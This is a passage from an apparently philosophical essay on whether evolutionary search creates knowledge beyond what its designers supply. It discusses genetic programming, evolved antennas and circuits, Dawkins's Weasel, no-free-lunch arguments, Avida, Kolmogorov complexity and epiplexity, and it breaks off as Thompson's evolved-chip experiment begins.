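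| Millikan and other selection theorists | A history of selection | Yes, if survival did the selecting; no, if a person did; disputed for a fitness function |

Only a selection theory supports the claim that evolved programs have meanings of their own and designed ones do not, and it supports the claim only for some evolved programs. It excludes a program that a person bred by hand, and it may include a designed program that learned by reward, if learning counts as selection. The meanings would also depend on what affected the selection. A tester bred on real coins could have a state that means "quarter", but one bred on invented numbers could not, because no quarter ever affected which testers survived.

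## Koza's genetic programming: what the search finds and what the human supplies

AM relied on Lenat's hand-written rules to decide what to try next and what was worth keeping. In genetic programming, random variation produces new candidates and a score determines which ones are kept. John Koza, a computer scientist at Stanford, made the method widely known in the 1990s. Its users provide some basic parts and a way to measure success, then let the search run. According to premise O2, designers supply whatever their procedures produce. That premise is harder to apply here than it was to AM, because the breeding procedure is the same for every subject.

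### Breeding programs

Genetic programming represents a program as a tree. In the tree for (x + 1) − 0, the subtraction is at the root and has two branches. One ends in 0, and the other leads to an addition whose branches are x and 1. The computer runs the program from the tips to the root, so it adds x and 1 and then subtracts 0. The tree is built from primitives, which are the inputs, the constants and functions such as addition.

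The search starts by growing random trees. It picks a primitive for the root, then one for each branch, and continues until every branch ends in an input or a constant. After that it repeats four steps:

1. Run every program and score it with the fitness function.
2. Pick parents at random, with a bias towards good scores.
3. Fill the next generation. Crossover swaps a random branch of one parent with a random branch of another. Mutation replaces a random branch with a newly grown one. Some programs go through unchanged.
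4. Stop if a program is good enough or time has run out. Otherwise go back to step 1.

A common way to pick a parent is to draw a few programs at random and take the best of them. A poor program can therefore still become a parent, and the best program in the population may not be picked. This helps the search escape dead ends like the one at 62 in the earlier number puzzle.

A branch is itself a small program, so any swap produces a tree that runs. The one danger in arithmetic is dividing by zero, which programmers usually handle by making the result 1.

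### A run with four programs

Koza and Poli, in *A Genetic Programming Tutorial*, work through a tiny example. The goal is a program whose output matches x² + x + 1 for every x from −1 to 1. A program's score is its error, which is the area between its curve and the target curve:

error = ∫₋₁¹ |program(x) − (x² + x + 1)| dx

Lower is better, and zero is a perfect match. These are the four random programs in the first generation:

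| Program | Simplified | Gap from the target | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| (x + 1) − 0 | x + 1 | x² | 0.67 |
| 1 + x × x | x² + 1 | x | 1.00 |
| 2 + 0 | 2 | x² + x − 1 | 1.70 |
| x × (−1 − (−2)) | x | x² + 1 | 2.67 |

(The tutorial prints 1.67 for the third program, but the area is 1.70.)

The search copies the first program unchanged. It then mutates the third by replacing the 2 with a random new branch, x ÷ x. The program now outputs 1 for every x, including 0 because of the rule about dividing by zero, and its error falls to 1.00.

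Finally, the search crosses the first two programs by swapping the branch x + 1 in the first with one of the two x's in the second. The first program becomes x − 0, which is no use. The second becomes 1 + (x + 1) × x, which multiplies out to x² + x + 1. Its error is zero, so the run ends.

Koza and Poli describe the winner as combining the x² of one parent with the x and the 1 of the other. In the algebra, though, that 1 is multiplied by x and supplies the linear term, while the constant comes from the parent with the x². The procedure has no rule about the terms of a polynomial. It swapped two branches, and the resulting expression happened to equal the target.

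The swap was more likely than it looks. Each parent has five places where a branch can start, and seven of the 25 possible swaps produce the target. Still, Koza and Poli call the example contrived. Real runs use thousands or millions of programs over many generations. Crossover produces about 90 percent of each new generation, copying produces 8 percent, and mutation produces 1 percent. The last 1 percent comes from changes to a program's overall layout, such as adding a subroutine.

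### A longer run

Spector, in *Intelligence Evolving*, a set of lecture slides, shows a more typical run. Lee Spector, a computer scientist at Hampshire College, set the target x³ − 0.2 and allowed only x, the constant 0.1 and the four functions of arithmetic. The score was the total error at ten values of x, from 0 to 0.9. Simplifying the programs on his slides gives this history:

| Generation | Best program, simplified | Total error |
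|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1x² ÷ (1 − x²) − 0.1 | 1.09 |
| 5 | x³ − 0.1x − 0.1 | 0.55 |
| 12 | x² − 0.2x − 0.19 | 0.25 |
| 22 | x³ − 0.2 | 0 |

The best program in generation 5 already had the cube, but the best one in generation 12 had lost it. The score measures how well the outputs fit, and a quadratic happened to fit better for a while. So the search did not move steadily towards the right formula, although its error kept falling.

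The program from generation 12 is messy, with 51 primitives compared with nine in the final one. One of its branches divides 0.1 by zero. The usual rule, which exists to prevent crashes, makes the result 1, and the rest of the program needs that 1 for its arithmetic to work. Spector supplied the rule, in a sense, but it would be odd to say that he supplied this use of it.

The final program looks planned because it needs all its parts. Without one of the two subtractions, its total error would be 1.0, nearly as high as that of the best random program. Spector uses this example to dispute the biochemist Michael Behe's argument that gradual evolution cannot directly produce a system that stops working when it loses any part.

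### What the person does first

Before a run, according to Koza and Poli, the user has to take five preparatory steps.

| Step | What it fixes | In the run for x² + x + 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Choose inputs and constants | What a program can refer to | x, and numbers from about −5 to 5 |
| Choose functions | What a program can do with them | Add, subtract, multiply, divide |
| Write a fitness function | What counts as success | The area between the two curves |
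| Choose settings for the run | Population size, the mix of variation steps, maximum program size | Four programs |
| Choose a stopping rule | When the search ends and which program is the result | An error below 0.01; the best program so far |

The user's choice of primitives determines which programs can exist. If the user leaves out multiplication and division, every program computes a straight line. The best possible line is x + 1.25, with an error of 0.5, and more breeding could not improve on it. Samuel's list of features limited his checkers program in much the same way.

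In both of these runs the fitness function contains the answer, because computing the error requires the target. O2 is easy to defend in such cases. But people mostly use genetic programming when they can recognize a solution but can't produce one. For example, someone who wants a robot to mop a room can supply primitives for moving, turning and swishing the mop, and score each program by how much of the floor the robot cleans, without specifying a route.

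One version of the method, the Genetic Programming Problem Solver, uses the same primitives for every problem: arithmetic, a conditional, numbers and the inputs. The search determines whether a program uses loops or subroutines, so the user has three steps to complete instead of five.

### Matching human inventors

In 1983 Arthur Samuel said the aim of the field was to get machines to do things that would be assumed to involve intelligence if people did them. Koza (2010), in *Human-competitive results produced by genetic programming*, turned this idea into eight criteria. A result is "human-competitive" if it meets at least one:

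- It matches or improves on a patented invention, or would deserve a patent today.
- It is at least as good as a result that a scientific journal accepted as new.
- It is at least as good as an entry in an archive of results kept by recognized experts.
- It is publishable as a new result, regardless of the fact that a machine produced it.
- It is at least as good as the latest human solution to a problem on which people have made steady progress.
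- It is at least as good as something that counted as an achievement when people first discovered it.
- It solves a problem of indisputable difficulty.
- It holds its own in a regulated contest against people or programs written by people.

Koza counted at least 76 human-competitive results from genetic programming, but the standard for inclusion was uneven. The list includes a soccer program that finished in the middle of a field of 34 human-written programs, as well as circuits that engineers had known for 80 years. Koza compiled the list himself, and many of the results came from his own group.

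The old circuits are still good evidence. In 1917 George Campbell received an American patent for a filter that passes some frequencies and blocks others, using simple components arranged like a ladder. Genetic programming produced the same arrangement in 1996. It also reproduced parts of an amplifier that Sidney Darlington patented in 1953, and a type of automatic controller that Albert Callender and Allan Stevenson patented in 1939. For circuits, the user supplies components such as resistors, capacitors and transistors, and a measure of how well the circuit does its job. The same set of components can be used for amplifiers, filters and many other circuits.

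Campbell did not invent the components of his filter either; his patent was for how he arranged them. If arranging known parts was an invention when he did it, a defender of O2 needs a reason to call it the user's work when a search does it. One possible reason is that Koza's group knew about ladder filters and may have unintentionally set up the search to find one. Lenat's knowledge of prime numbers raised the same worry about AM. But according to Koza, most of the evolved designs that did the same job as a patented one did it in a new way and would not have infringed the patent. If knowledge of the old patents had influenced the set-up, one would expect more copies.

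In at least one case, there was no earlier design that could have leaked into the search. A common type of industrial controller reacts to the size of an error, how long it has lasted and how fast it is changing, and engineers have standard rules for weighting each. In 2002 Martin Keane, Koza and Matthew Streeter evolved better rules, along with three new types of controller, and they received a patent in 2005. The run took almost 29 days on a machine with 1,000 processing nodes.

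### An antenna and some quantum circuits

NASA launched the three small satellites of its Space Technology 5 mission on 22 March 2006, with antennas designed by evolutionary search. The team ran one search that bred trees of instructions for building an antenna, as genetic programming does, and another that varied a list of numbers describing its shape. Hornby, Lohn and Linden report that the best antenna from each search outperformed the mission contractor's hand-designed one, a quadrifilar helix, in which four wires wind around a common axis. The evolved antennas looked odd and organic, and an expert would probably never have drawn them. Lohn, Hornby and colleagues expected them to be the first evolved hardware in space.

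NASA then altered the satellites' orbit, so the antennas had to meet new requirements. According to *Computer-Automated Evolution of Spacecraft X-Band Antennas*, the team made only minimal changes to the two searches, mostly to their fitness functions, and new antennas followed within a few weeks. The engineers had to supply a new description of what the antenna had to do, but they didn't have to think of a new shape.

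Spector shared an award with the NASA team in 2004 for his work evolving quantum circuits, which are sequences of operations for a quantum computer. In the newspaper article *And now, digital evolution*, Spector (2005) says he finds such circuits extremely difficult to design or even understand. He writes, "I could never have produced the results on my own." He thinks evolution "did the heavy lifting", although he provided the ingredients and wrote the programs for variation and selection.

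His group's circuits included some that beat any ordinary computer at two well-known problems. These were rediscoveries, because people had already published quantum methods for both. A circuit for a third problem was better than any published one. Another result was a way to send information through a quantum gate that people had thought could not carry any.

Samuel's program played checkers better than he did, and Spector's search designed better quantum circuits than he could. Spector's case is the bigger problem for the origin argument. Even a weak checkers player knows that good play wins games, and Samuel picked features that seemed relevant to winning, but Spector says he lacked even a good understanding of the circuits he was breeding.

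### Only short programs

Quantum circuits, filters and antennas are small objects. Genetic programming was originally meant to automate programming in general, and its record there is poor. As of 2018, nobody had evolved from scratch, without human help, a program that would take an average experienced programmer an hour or more to write. AI Programmer, a system from 2017, took 5,700 generations to evolve a program that printed "hi" followed by random characters, and more than six million to evolve one that printed "I love all humans". In a 2009 literature review, the computer scientists Woodward and Bai found no evolved program with loops nested more than two deep.

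The most plausible explanation is that working software is sparse and scattered among possible programs. A small change to x² + x + 1 usually gives a slightly different curve and a slightly different score. A small change to a payroll program usually makes it crash or pay everyone nothing. A program one step from working can then get the same score as a hopeless one, which leaves selection no basis for choosing between them. Lenat's heuristics had posed the same difficulty.

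Scoring the programs is also difficult. A fitness function for an operating system would have to cover everything people might do with it, and writing one could take as much work as writing the system. The physicist David Deutsch makes a stronger version of this argument in a passage quoted in *David Deutsch on why we don't have AGI yet*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong. He argues that evolving a program that thinks as generally as a person would require an automatic test for such thinking, and that nobody could write the test without already knowing how to write the program.

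Natural selection produced people without testing for general thinking, because selecting for survival and reproduction was enough. A score only has to pick out the better of two candidates more often than chance. But the philosophers Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom estimated that simulating a billion years of nervous system evolution in one year would take 10^31 to 10^44 operations per second, while the fastest supercomputers of 2018 managed about 10^17. Koza and Poli themselves thought genetic programming might need centuries to breed a program that could pass for a human in conversation.

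The one-hour standard is meant to exclude toy problems, but an average programmer given an hour would not have found Spector's new quantum circuit or the controllers that Keane, Koza and Streeter patented. Critics call such results optimization rather than programming. That is a fair description of the search that tuned a list of numbers for an antenna, but it is less accurate where the search chose the parts and how to connect them, which is most of what people mean by design. These searches built nothing large until language models began to propose the changes.

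### The program or the search?

Samuel's trained program played the games itself, so the skill clearly belonged to that program. A filter evolved by genetic programming only filters signals. Neither the filter nor the program that describes it can design another filter, so if anything here is skilled at design, it is the whole search.

David Fogel, who runs a company that applies evolutionary methods, accepts this and thinks nature works the same way. In *Evolving Solutions that are Competitive with Humans*, he defines intelligence as a system's ability to adapt its behaviour to meet its goals in a range of environments. He attributes intelligence to the evolving line of frogs because the line, not any individual frog, invented poison and camouflage. By the same standard, he considers Deep Blue, the machine that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov, no more intelligent than a hammer.

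By this definition, the antenna search does only moderately well. When NASA changed its environment by altering the orbit, the search adapted only after people had rewritten its goal, whereas frog lineages adapt without anyone restating a goal.

Spector also wants AI researchers to give evolution more attention. His slides list proposed components of a mind, from Aristotle's logic to artificial neurons and Samuel's learning strategy, all of which model something that evolution produced. He quotes a call for the field to model evolution's "processes" as well as its products. Interest in the idea has revived. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* (2026) describes a paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* about "evolvable AI", meaning AI systems that undergo evolution.

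### Deutsch's suspicion

Deutsch doubts that artificial evolution has ever created any knowledge. He is familiar with the field's prominent results, since one of the problems that Spector's circuits solved is named after him. He also does not rule out thinking machines. According to *AGI and the Beginning of Infinity*, he wrote in 2011 that AI had made no progress because "we do not understand how creativity works", and that programming it would be easy once we did.

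Deutsch gives the example of a student who wants to evolve a robot that walks. The student designs legs, joints and sensors for walking, then writes subroutines, such as one for veering by any given angle, until a few commands in this home-made language are enough to describe a sensible way of getting about. The student starts the evolutionary search only after this work is done, and the search shuffles the commands and keeps whatever works. When the robot walks well, Deutsch thinks the obvious explanation is the student's own creativity. The student is also badly placed to judge this, because a subroutine written for walking may handle many situations its author never considered.

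This is a better argument than O2, because Deutsch asks where the knowledge in a particular result came from and allows that it could have come from the program. It also fits Lenat's experience with EURISKO, which produced useful variation only after he designed a language in which small changes made sense. Koza reports that many of the 76 results used the representations that engineers in each field normally use, and those contain a good deal of engineering knowledge.

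But a good language does not contain everything that can be said in it. Foxes evolved using a genetic code that took shape billions of years before they existed. Deutsch is struck by how much that code can describe, but nobody would say it already contained the knowledge of how to hunt voles. Likewise, a set of resistors and capacitors does not already contain the designs of the circuits that can be built from it.

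One way to test how much the user's language contributes is to write programs in it at random. If its primitives hold most of the knowledge, random programs should do nearly as well as bred ones, given the same number of attempts. The first generation of every run is a small sample of random programs. They are usually very poor, and Koza notes that the best of them often has only a few parts that do anything. The intricate designs come later, after selection. This doesn't measure the user's contribution exactly, but it is hard to reconcile with the view that the user supplies everything.

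### Has anyone passed his test?

Deutsch proposes a stricter experiment. The experimenter starts with a robot that is already in use for some other purpose and happens to be able to walk, and designs no special language for it. The experimenter then replaces the program in the memory of its ordinary processor with random numbers, uses the kinds of error that such processors make anyway as mutations, and simulates any number of generations. If the robot ever walks better than it did originally, Deutsch says he is mistaken, and if it goes on improving after that, he is very much mistaken.

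Nobody appears to have done this. None of the results in this section qualifies, because people chose primitives suited to the job (quantum gates, electronic components or pieces of wire).

Fogel's checkers program comes closer in one respect. He and Kumar Chellapilla evolved neural networks to evaluate positions, starting from random connection weights. The networks received only the number, type and location of the pieces, with none of the features that Samuel had written by hand. Their only feedback was a total number of points after a series of games, not the result of each game. After 100 generations they could compete with middling players on the internet. The researchers then changed the inputs so that the networks could take account of the board's two dimensions. After 840 generations the best network, Blondie24, competed with human experts and ranked in the top 500 of more than 120,000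 players on one site.

A network of weighted connections is a general-purpose form, not one designed for checkers, so it leaves little room for the researchers' knowledge of the game. Deutsch could fairly point to the change to the inputs as an exception, since the networks improved much more after people added information about the board. He could also say that the researchers chose a form in which small changes have small effects, while his robot would have to use an ordinary processor.

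That last requirement makes the test less informative, because a single wrong bit can halt an ordinary processor, leaving selection almost nothing to work with. A success would refute Deutsch, but a failure might only mean that commercial processors are a bad medium for evolution. He would probably reply that this is his point, because he thinks the language has to evolve along with whatever it describes, as it did early in the history of life. Two later experiments remove different parts of the usual human contribution. Adrian Thompson let a search configure a chip's hardware directly, and others have let random code run with no fitness function.

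## Dawkins's Weasel and Avida: does an evolving program only return what its designer put in?

Deutsch suspects that the knowledge in an evolved program was there before the evolution started. That is true of a well-known program Richard Dawkins wrote for *The Blind Watchmaker* (1986). It breeds strings of letters until one reads METHINKS IT IS LIKE A WEASEL, a line from *Hamlet*.

The target line, METHINKS IT IS LIKE A WEASEL, has 28 characters, each one of the 26 capital letters or a space. That makes 27^28, or about 10^40, possible strings. Specifying one takes 28 × log₂ 27 ≈ 133 bits, so typing the line by chance is about as likely as calling 133 coin tosses correctly. Dawkins's program starts with a random string, copies it many times with occasional errors, and repeats the process with the copy that best matches the target. In the run he printed, generation 30 was METHINGS IT ISWLIKE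 B WECSEL, and generation 43 was the target.

The program had to contain the line to count matching letters, so anyone could have read the line in the code. Premise O2, that designers supply whatever their procedures produce, is true of this output. Dawkins wanted to show how much faster a search becomes when small gains accumulate. He warned that the program was misleading as a model of evolution, because evolution has no distant target.

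### Measuring the help

Dembski and Marks (2009), in *Conservation of Information in Search*, proposed a measure of how much help a search gets. Robert Marks is an engineer, and William Dembski is a leading proponent of intelligent design, the view that some features of living things must be the work of an intelligent designer. They compare p, the chance that a blind search succeeds, with q, the chance that the assisted search does. The "active information" is the number of bits by which the help reduces the difficulty:

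I₊ = (−log₂ p) − (−log₂ q) = log₂(q/p)

Their example is a lock with five wheels, each numbered 0 to 9. With eight different guesses at its 100,000 combinations, the difficulty of finding the right one is 13.6 bits. Knowing that all the digits are even leaves only 3,125 combinations and lowers the difficulty to 8.6 bits, so that knowledge contributes 5 bits. If any digit is actually odd, a search limited to those combinations can't succeed.

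Finding the Weasel line in a single blind guess has a difficulty of 133 bits. A search that is certain to find the line has q = 1, so its active information is the full 133 bits. Some of this comes from guessing more than once. If each of the 43 generations had 100 copies, for instance, the program made 4,300 guesses. That many guesses would give a blind search log₂ 4,300 ≈ 12 bits, so the other 121 come from the score.

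Dembski and Marks model the program a little differently from Dawkins's description, in which a copying error can spoil a letter that was already right. In their version, correct letters lock into place, and the chance of having the whole line after Q guesses is

q = (1 − (26/27)^Q)^28

After 100 guesses this is about 52 percent, which gives 132 bits of active information. The difference between the versions hardly affects the accounting.

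Dembski and Marks conclude that it is "inappropriate" to describe evolutionary algorithms as creating novel information, because the information comes from the programmer. But active information only compares a search's success rate with the rate expected by chance, and doesn't identify where any advantage came from. The 12 bits from repeated guessing count as active information, although guessing again requires no knowledge of the target.

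A high figure also doesn't mean that the score contains the answer, as the mopping robot showed. In a later book, Dawkins described programs that breed spider webs and score them by how many flies they catch. Such programs could beat blind chance by an enormous factor, even though the score doesn't specify a web design.

### No free lunch

The case for tracing all help back to the programmer leans on a mathematical result from Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*. They consider a finite number of candidates and a finite number of possible scores, and then every possible fitness function f, meaning every way of assigning scores to candidates. Take any two search methods, a and b, and any sequence of scores d that a search might see in its first m tries. Then

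Σ_f P(d | f, m, a) = Σ_f P(d | f, m, b)

All search methods do equally well when averaged over all possible fitness functions, so a method that moves uphill finds high scores no faster than one that moves downhill or picks at random.

To see why, suppose there are three candidates, A, B and C, and each scores 0 or 1, which makes eight possible fitness functions. One search always tries A and then B. Another tries A, then B if A scored 1 or C if A scored 0. Across the eight functions, each search gets the score sequences 0-0, 0-1, 1-0 and 1-1 twice each, so the second search gains nothing by reacting to the first score.

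The theorem counts only tries of new candidates, and it covers only searches that learn about a candidate by scoring it. Its most important assumption is that every fitness function gets equal weight. Häggström, in *Intelligent design and the NFL theorems*, points out that this amounts to drawing each candidate's score independently at random. He compares it to looking for the ace of spades in a shuffled deck spread face down, where no order of turning over the cards is better than any other. With scores drawn this way, a string with 27 letters of the Weasel line right would be no more likely to score well than gibberish.

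Häggström was answering Dembski, who had used the theorem in a 2002 book to argue that natural selection can't produce complex organisms. If fitness worked like the shuffled deck, changing a single letter of a healthy person's DNA would be as disastrous as writing a new genome at random, and human DNA mutates so often that none of us would be alive. In reality, similar genomes tend to build similar bodies, so their fitness tends to be similar too, and a search that makes small changes to good candidates can exploit this. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) argues that in machine learning, too, the problems people care about share a lot of structure, and that a preference for simple answers is enough for learning from data that has a simple description.

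So a successful search has to suit its problem, as Wolpert and Macready themselves emphasize, but the designer can often arrange this with a very general assumption. For example, an engineer can correctly assume that small changes to a bent wire will have small effects on its reception, and use that to guide the search, without knowing what the winning antenna will look like.

### Programs that copy themselves

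Avida, a software platform for evolution experiments, is a harder case for O2 than Weasel is because its scoring rule contains no target program. *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (Lenski, Ofria and colleagues, *Nature*, 2003) reports the best-known Avida experiment. Avida's "digital organisms" are short programs that copy themselves with occasional errors.

Each organism is a loop of instructions drawn from a set of 26. The researchers wrote the first organism by hand. It had 50 instructions, of which 15 did the copying and 35 did nothing. They filled a grid of 3,600 cells with identical copies. Whenever an organism finished copying itself, its offspring replaced either a neighbour or its parent. An organism that ran faster therefore left more descendants.

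Organisms could speed up by performing logic functions on strings of 32 bits. Only one of the 26 instructions, nand, does any logic. It gives 0 when both inputs are 1, and otherwise gives 1. An organism has to build every other function by combining nands with instructions that read, move and output the strings. A function that needs at least n nands multiplied the organism's speed by 2^n, once per lifetime:

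| Function | Fewest nands | Speed multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| NOT, NAND | 1 | 2 |
| AND, OR-NOT | 2 | 4 |
| OR, AND-NOT | 3 | 8 |
| NOR, XOR | 4 | 16 |
| EQU | 5 | 32 |

EQU outputs a 1 wherever the two inputs agree and a 0 wherever they differ. The organism got no reward if any of the 32 bits was wrong.

Lenski and colleagues ran 50 populations with all nine rewards, each from a different random starting number, and 23 of them evolved EQU. They rewarded only EQU in another 50 populations, and none evolved it, even though these populations tested more programs on average (21.5 million against 12.2 million). They also tried every way of leaving out the reward for one or two of the simpler functions. This made 36 environments, and they ran ten populations in each. EQU evolved at least once in each of these environments, and in 124 of the 360 populations.

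The software recorded every ancestor, so the researchers could trace one lineage in full. EQU appeared at the 111th change, in a program of 60 instructions. Removing any one of 35 of those instructions destroyed the function, and 22 of the 35 also served simpler functions. The mutation just before EQU appeared broke NAND and cut the organism's fitness by more than half. When the researchers undid that mutation in the first organism with EQU, EQU disappeared too. Nobody had planned a route through a harmful mutation, and the other populations that reached EQU took different routes, of between 51 and 721 changes.

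### Was the design in the rewards?

Critics took the result of 0 out of 50 as evidence that the program depended on its designers' choices. Mind Matters' *Can computers simply evolve greater intelligence?*, an article on a website sympathetic to intelligent design, argues that nothing complex evolved unless the researchers built exactly the right environment, so that design "can be moved, but not removed". Ewert, Dembski and Marks, in *Evolutionary Synthesis of Nand Logic*, describe the rewards for simpler functions as a staircase of active information. They also found that a simpler evolutionary search, given the same prior knowledge, reached the target with far fewer instructions than Avida.

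Lenski and colleagues expected the complaint that they had "stacked the deck", and answered that evolutionary theory requires complex features to evolve from simpler ones that were already useful. The Panda's Thumb's *Once again, desperately dissing Avida* (2014) adds that Avida's programs really copy themselves, vary and undergo selection, so Avida is not a simulation of evolution.

The critics are right that the rewards for simpler functions mattered and that people chose them, but not that the set of rewards had to be exactly right, since EQU still evolved in all 36 versions that left some out. The fact that another search finds EQU faster also doesn't show that the answer was built into Avida.

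Dawkins's scoring rule contained all 28 characters of the Weasel line. Avida's reward for EQU contained none of the instructions for performing it, only the correct output for each pair of input bits, which takes four bits to state. The first organisms to perform EQU needed a median of at least 28 instructions. Spelling out 28 instructions from a set of 26 takes about 132 bits, almost exactly as many as the Weasel line. The comparison shows how little a description of a task can reveal about how to do it, but it isn't a strict measure of what the search achieved, because many different programs perform EQU while only one string matches the Weasel line.

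Avida is still a modest achievement if the standard is doing something its designers couldn't. The software could already perform EQU in another form, because it had to work out the correct answer to check the one a program gave. The researchers had also written their own program for EQU in 19 of Avida's instructions. The populations found new ways to perform EQU, whereas Spector's search found quantum circuits that he couldn't have designed.

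The rewards were also very large. Nelson and Sanford, in *The effects of low-impact mutations in digital organisms*, found that no new logic functions evolved when mutations changed fitness by about 7.5 percent or less. In the original experiment, the reward for even the simplest function doubled an organism's speed. This seriously limits Avida as a model of biology, where most useful mutations probably have small effects. It also shows that the result depended on a setting the researchers chose, though a larger reward still doesn't supply the code for the function. Mind Matters is also right that a person wrote the copying loop. Later experiments, in which self-copying programs arose from random code, used neither a hand-written copying loop nor these rewards.

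In 2009 the mathematician Ronald Meester made a more general complaint. He accepted that the no-free-lunch theorem has no bearing on evolution in nature, but he thought it showed that simulations are inherently goal-directed, because a programmer always picks a fitness function and a search that suits it. Blancke, Boudry and Braeckman, in *Simulation of biological evolution under attack, but not really*, reply that the same reasoning would rule out weather forecasts. Meteorologists carefully choose a model's equations to get good forecasts, but that doesn't make the storms goal-directed. The comparison also works against O2, because writing the equations didn't tell the meteorologists whether it would rain on a given day.

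Dembski has since broadened his argument. *The Search for a Search*, by Dembski and Marks, asks where the help comes from if only an assisted search can succeed. A podcast episode, Intelligent Design the Future's *Applying Information Conservation to Biological Origins* (2026), presents his answer as a law that a search only redistributes information from existing sources. Even if this is true, those sources can include the world, as when facts about flies help shape the evolution of frogs that catch them, whereas O2 needs the source to be the designer. The law would also apply to the evolution of human brains, which Dembski might welcome, because he believes a designer is responsible for living things. But then, by O3, human intelligence would belong to that designer too, and the origin argument would no longer distinguish programs from people.

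### The shortest description

A different result does set a limit on what any program can produce. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x, written K(x), is the length of the shortest program that prints x. A million digits of π have a low complexity, because a short program can calculate them. A million random coin tosses almost certainly have a high one, because there is no shorter way to give them than to list them. For any program f,

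K(f(x)) ≤ K(x) + K(f) + c

where c is a small constant that doesn't depend on x. The proof is easy. To describe the output, describe the input and the program, and add a fixed instruction to run one on the other. This is the most precise version of "nothing comes out which has not been put in", and it is true.

The argument that an evolving program only returns what its designer put in applies fully to Avida. The "random" mutations came from a formula that starts from a given number, so the software, the settings and that number together determine everything that evolved in a population. In that sense, the evolved programs add nothing to what the researchers supplied. Yet the researchers had to run all 50 populations to find out which 23 would evolve EQU, because they could not tell from the starting numbers.

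Mind Matters' *Can AI Really Evolve into Superintelligence All by Itself?* (2020) quotes the programmer Eric Holloway, who thinks that limits of this kind prevent evolving programs from ever reaching fundamental insights, and that humans are the only known source of such insights. But the bound applies to the length of descriptions, which is different from difficulty or insight. A one-page program can take a mathematical statement, go through every possible text from the shortest up, and stop at the first valid proof. If a statement has a proof, this program will eventually find one, so K(proof) is at most K(statement) plus a constant. By this measure, even the hardest proof in history contains almost nothing beyond the statement it proves, and the mathematician who found it contributed almost nothing. The bound is correct, but it can't be measuring what people admire in mathematicians. Language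 models have also settled open mathematical problems since Holloway spoke.

The bound is no easier to apply to a trained neural network. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of AlphaZero, which learned chess without human games. The rules of chess and the learning procedure are both short, so the trained network also has a short description, "run this procedure", even though its weights take up megabytes. The program plays terribly before training and better than any person afterwards, but the length of its shortest description barely changes, so that length can't be an upper limit on its skill.

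### Information gained by computing

Finzi and colleagues trace the puzzle to an assumption in the classical theory, which imagines an observer with unlimited computing power. For such an observer, the rules of chess already contain perfect play. Nobody is in that position, so they define information for an observer who has only a limited time, T. Of all the models P that run within that time, find the one that minimizes

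|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)]

The first term is the length of the model in bits. The second is the average number of bits needed to specify the data X given the model, so it measures how unpredictable the data remain. For the best model, Finzi and colleagues call the first term the "epiplexity" of the data, which is the structure that the observer can learn, and the second the time-bounded entropy, which is what looks like noise.

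They tested this on cellular automata, rows of cells that are each on or off. At every step, a fixed rule sets each cell based on its own state and those of its two neighbours. Three cells have eight possible patterns, so eight bits fully specify a rule. The researchers ran three rules for 48 steps on rows of 64 cells, then trained language models to predict the last row from the first.

| Rule | What happened in training | Learnable structure | Apparent noise |
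|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | The model soon predicted perfectly | Little | Little |
| 30 | The model made no progress | Almost none | As much as possible |
| 54 | The model kept slowly improving | A lot | Some |

All three rules are the same length, and the computer did the same amount of work for each. A person who supplies eight bits may get something trivial, something hopeless or something with a lot to learn in it, and can't easily tell which by looking at the bits.

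A second experiment with rule 54 shows what the extra structure consists of. A model with enough computing power can learn the short rule and apply it step by step. A model without enough has to find shortcuts, apparently by learning which moving shapes appear in the rows and what happens when they collide. Those shortcuts take longer to describe than the rule itself. When Finzi and colleagues increased the computing power past a certain point, the step-by-step method became the better one and the measured structure suddenly dropped. Only a limited observer therefore needs the catalogue of shapes. People are limited observers too, and much of what we call understanding, such as knowing about storms and not just molecules of air, seems to be of this kind.

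A learner can also acquire a method that the process that generated its data never used. Finzi and colleagues generated sequences of eight symbols from tables giving the chance that each symbol follows another. They gave the model part of each table and hid the rest. To predict well, the model had to use the visible part and estimate the hidden part from the sequence so far, and its final accuracy matched that of a method that does both. The program that generated the sequences only looked up numbers in the table, without inferring anything. Finzi and colleagues compare this to a murder mystery. The author may choose the culprit at the start, but a reader who wants to name the culprit early has to work it out from the evidence.

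Finzi and colleagues suspect, but have not proved, that no analogue of the Kolmogorov bound holds for limited observers, so that the best model of some data could exceed the program that generated the data by any amount. Under a standard assumption in cryptography, they have proved only that epiplexity can grow slowly without limit, so the evidence for large amounts of structure comes from experiments. Their quickest estimate of epiplexity, based on how fast a network's errors fall during training, is typically several times higher than their more rigorous one. They also caution that a model may learn a lot of structure that is no use for a particular task, so epiplexity is not a measure of intelligence.

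A defender of O2 has a better objection. *Financial Epiplexity* (2026), a paper about markets, notes that the structure in simulated data can vanish for a learner who has the simulator's code, when information is measured "conditional on that code". The designer has the code, but code that makes the results easy to describe doesn't necessarily make them easy to know. *Are We Ready for AI-Driven Discovery?* (2026) makes this distinction for physics, where running a simulation turns structure that was only implicit in the equations into a form researchers can use. If the designer also has to run the program to find out what it does, then running it contributed something the designer did not have.

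### Experience adds input

The Kolmogorov bound also has a term, K(x), for the complexity of the input. The output of a program with no input can exceed the complexity of its code by at most a constant. If the program takes in data, the limit rises with the complexity of that data. The same is true of people. The human genome has about 3 billion pairs of DNA letters, or at most 6 billion bits, and a person who grew up with no experience of the world would know very little, whatever their genes.

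Weasel's designer also supplies its input, and the same is mostly true of Avida. It is much less plausible that the designer supplies the input when a program learns from records nobody has read in full, or from instruments pointed at something nobody understands. An astronomer who trains a program on telescope images chooses the telescope and where to aim it, but if the program learns to recognize a kind of exploding star that astronomers had overlooked, the astronomer did not supply what it learned about those stars.

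## Thompson's evolved chip: a search that used physics its designer had not modelled

Avida ran entirely in software, so its evolving programs could respond only to conditions that the researchers had coded. *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (Thompson, 1997) describes a search in which every candidate was a real electronic circuit. Adrian Thompson, a computer scientist at the University of Sussex, first presented the experiment in 1996. The experiment tests premise O1 of the origin argument, that what a program does with an input follows from its instructions alone.

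### Telling two tones apart

Thompson used a field-programmable gate array, a chip whose circuits a computer can rewire by writing bits into the chip's memory. The chip had a grid of 64 × 64 cells, each connected to its four neighbours and able to compute any logic function of two inputs. Thompson limited the search to a 10 × 10 corner. Each cell took 18 bits to configure, so a string of 1,800 bits described a whole circuit, and there were about 10^542 possible strings.

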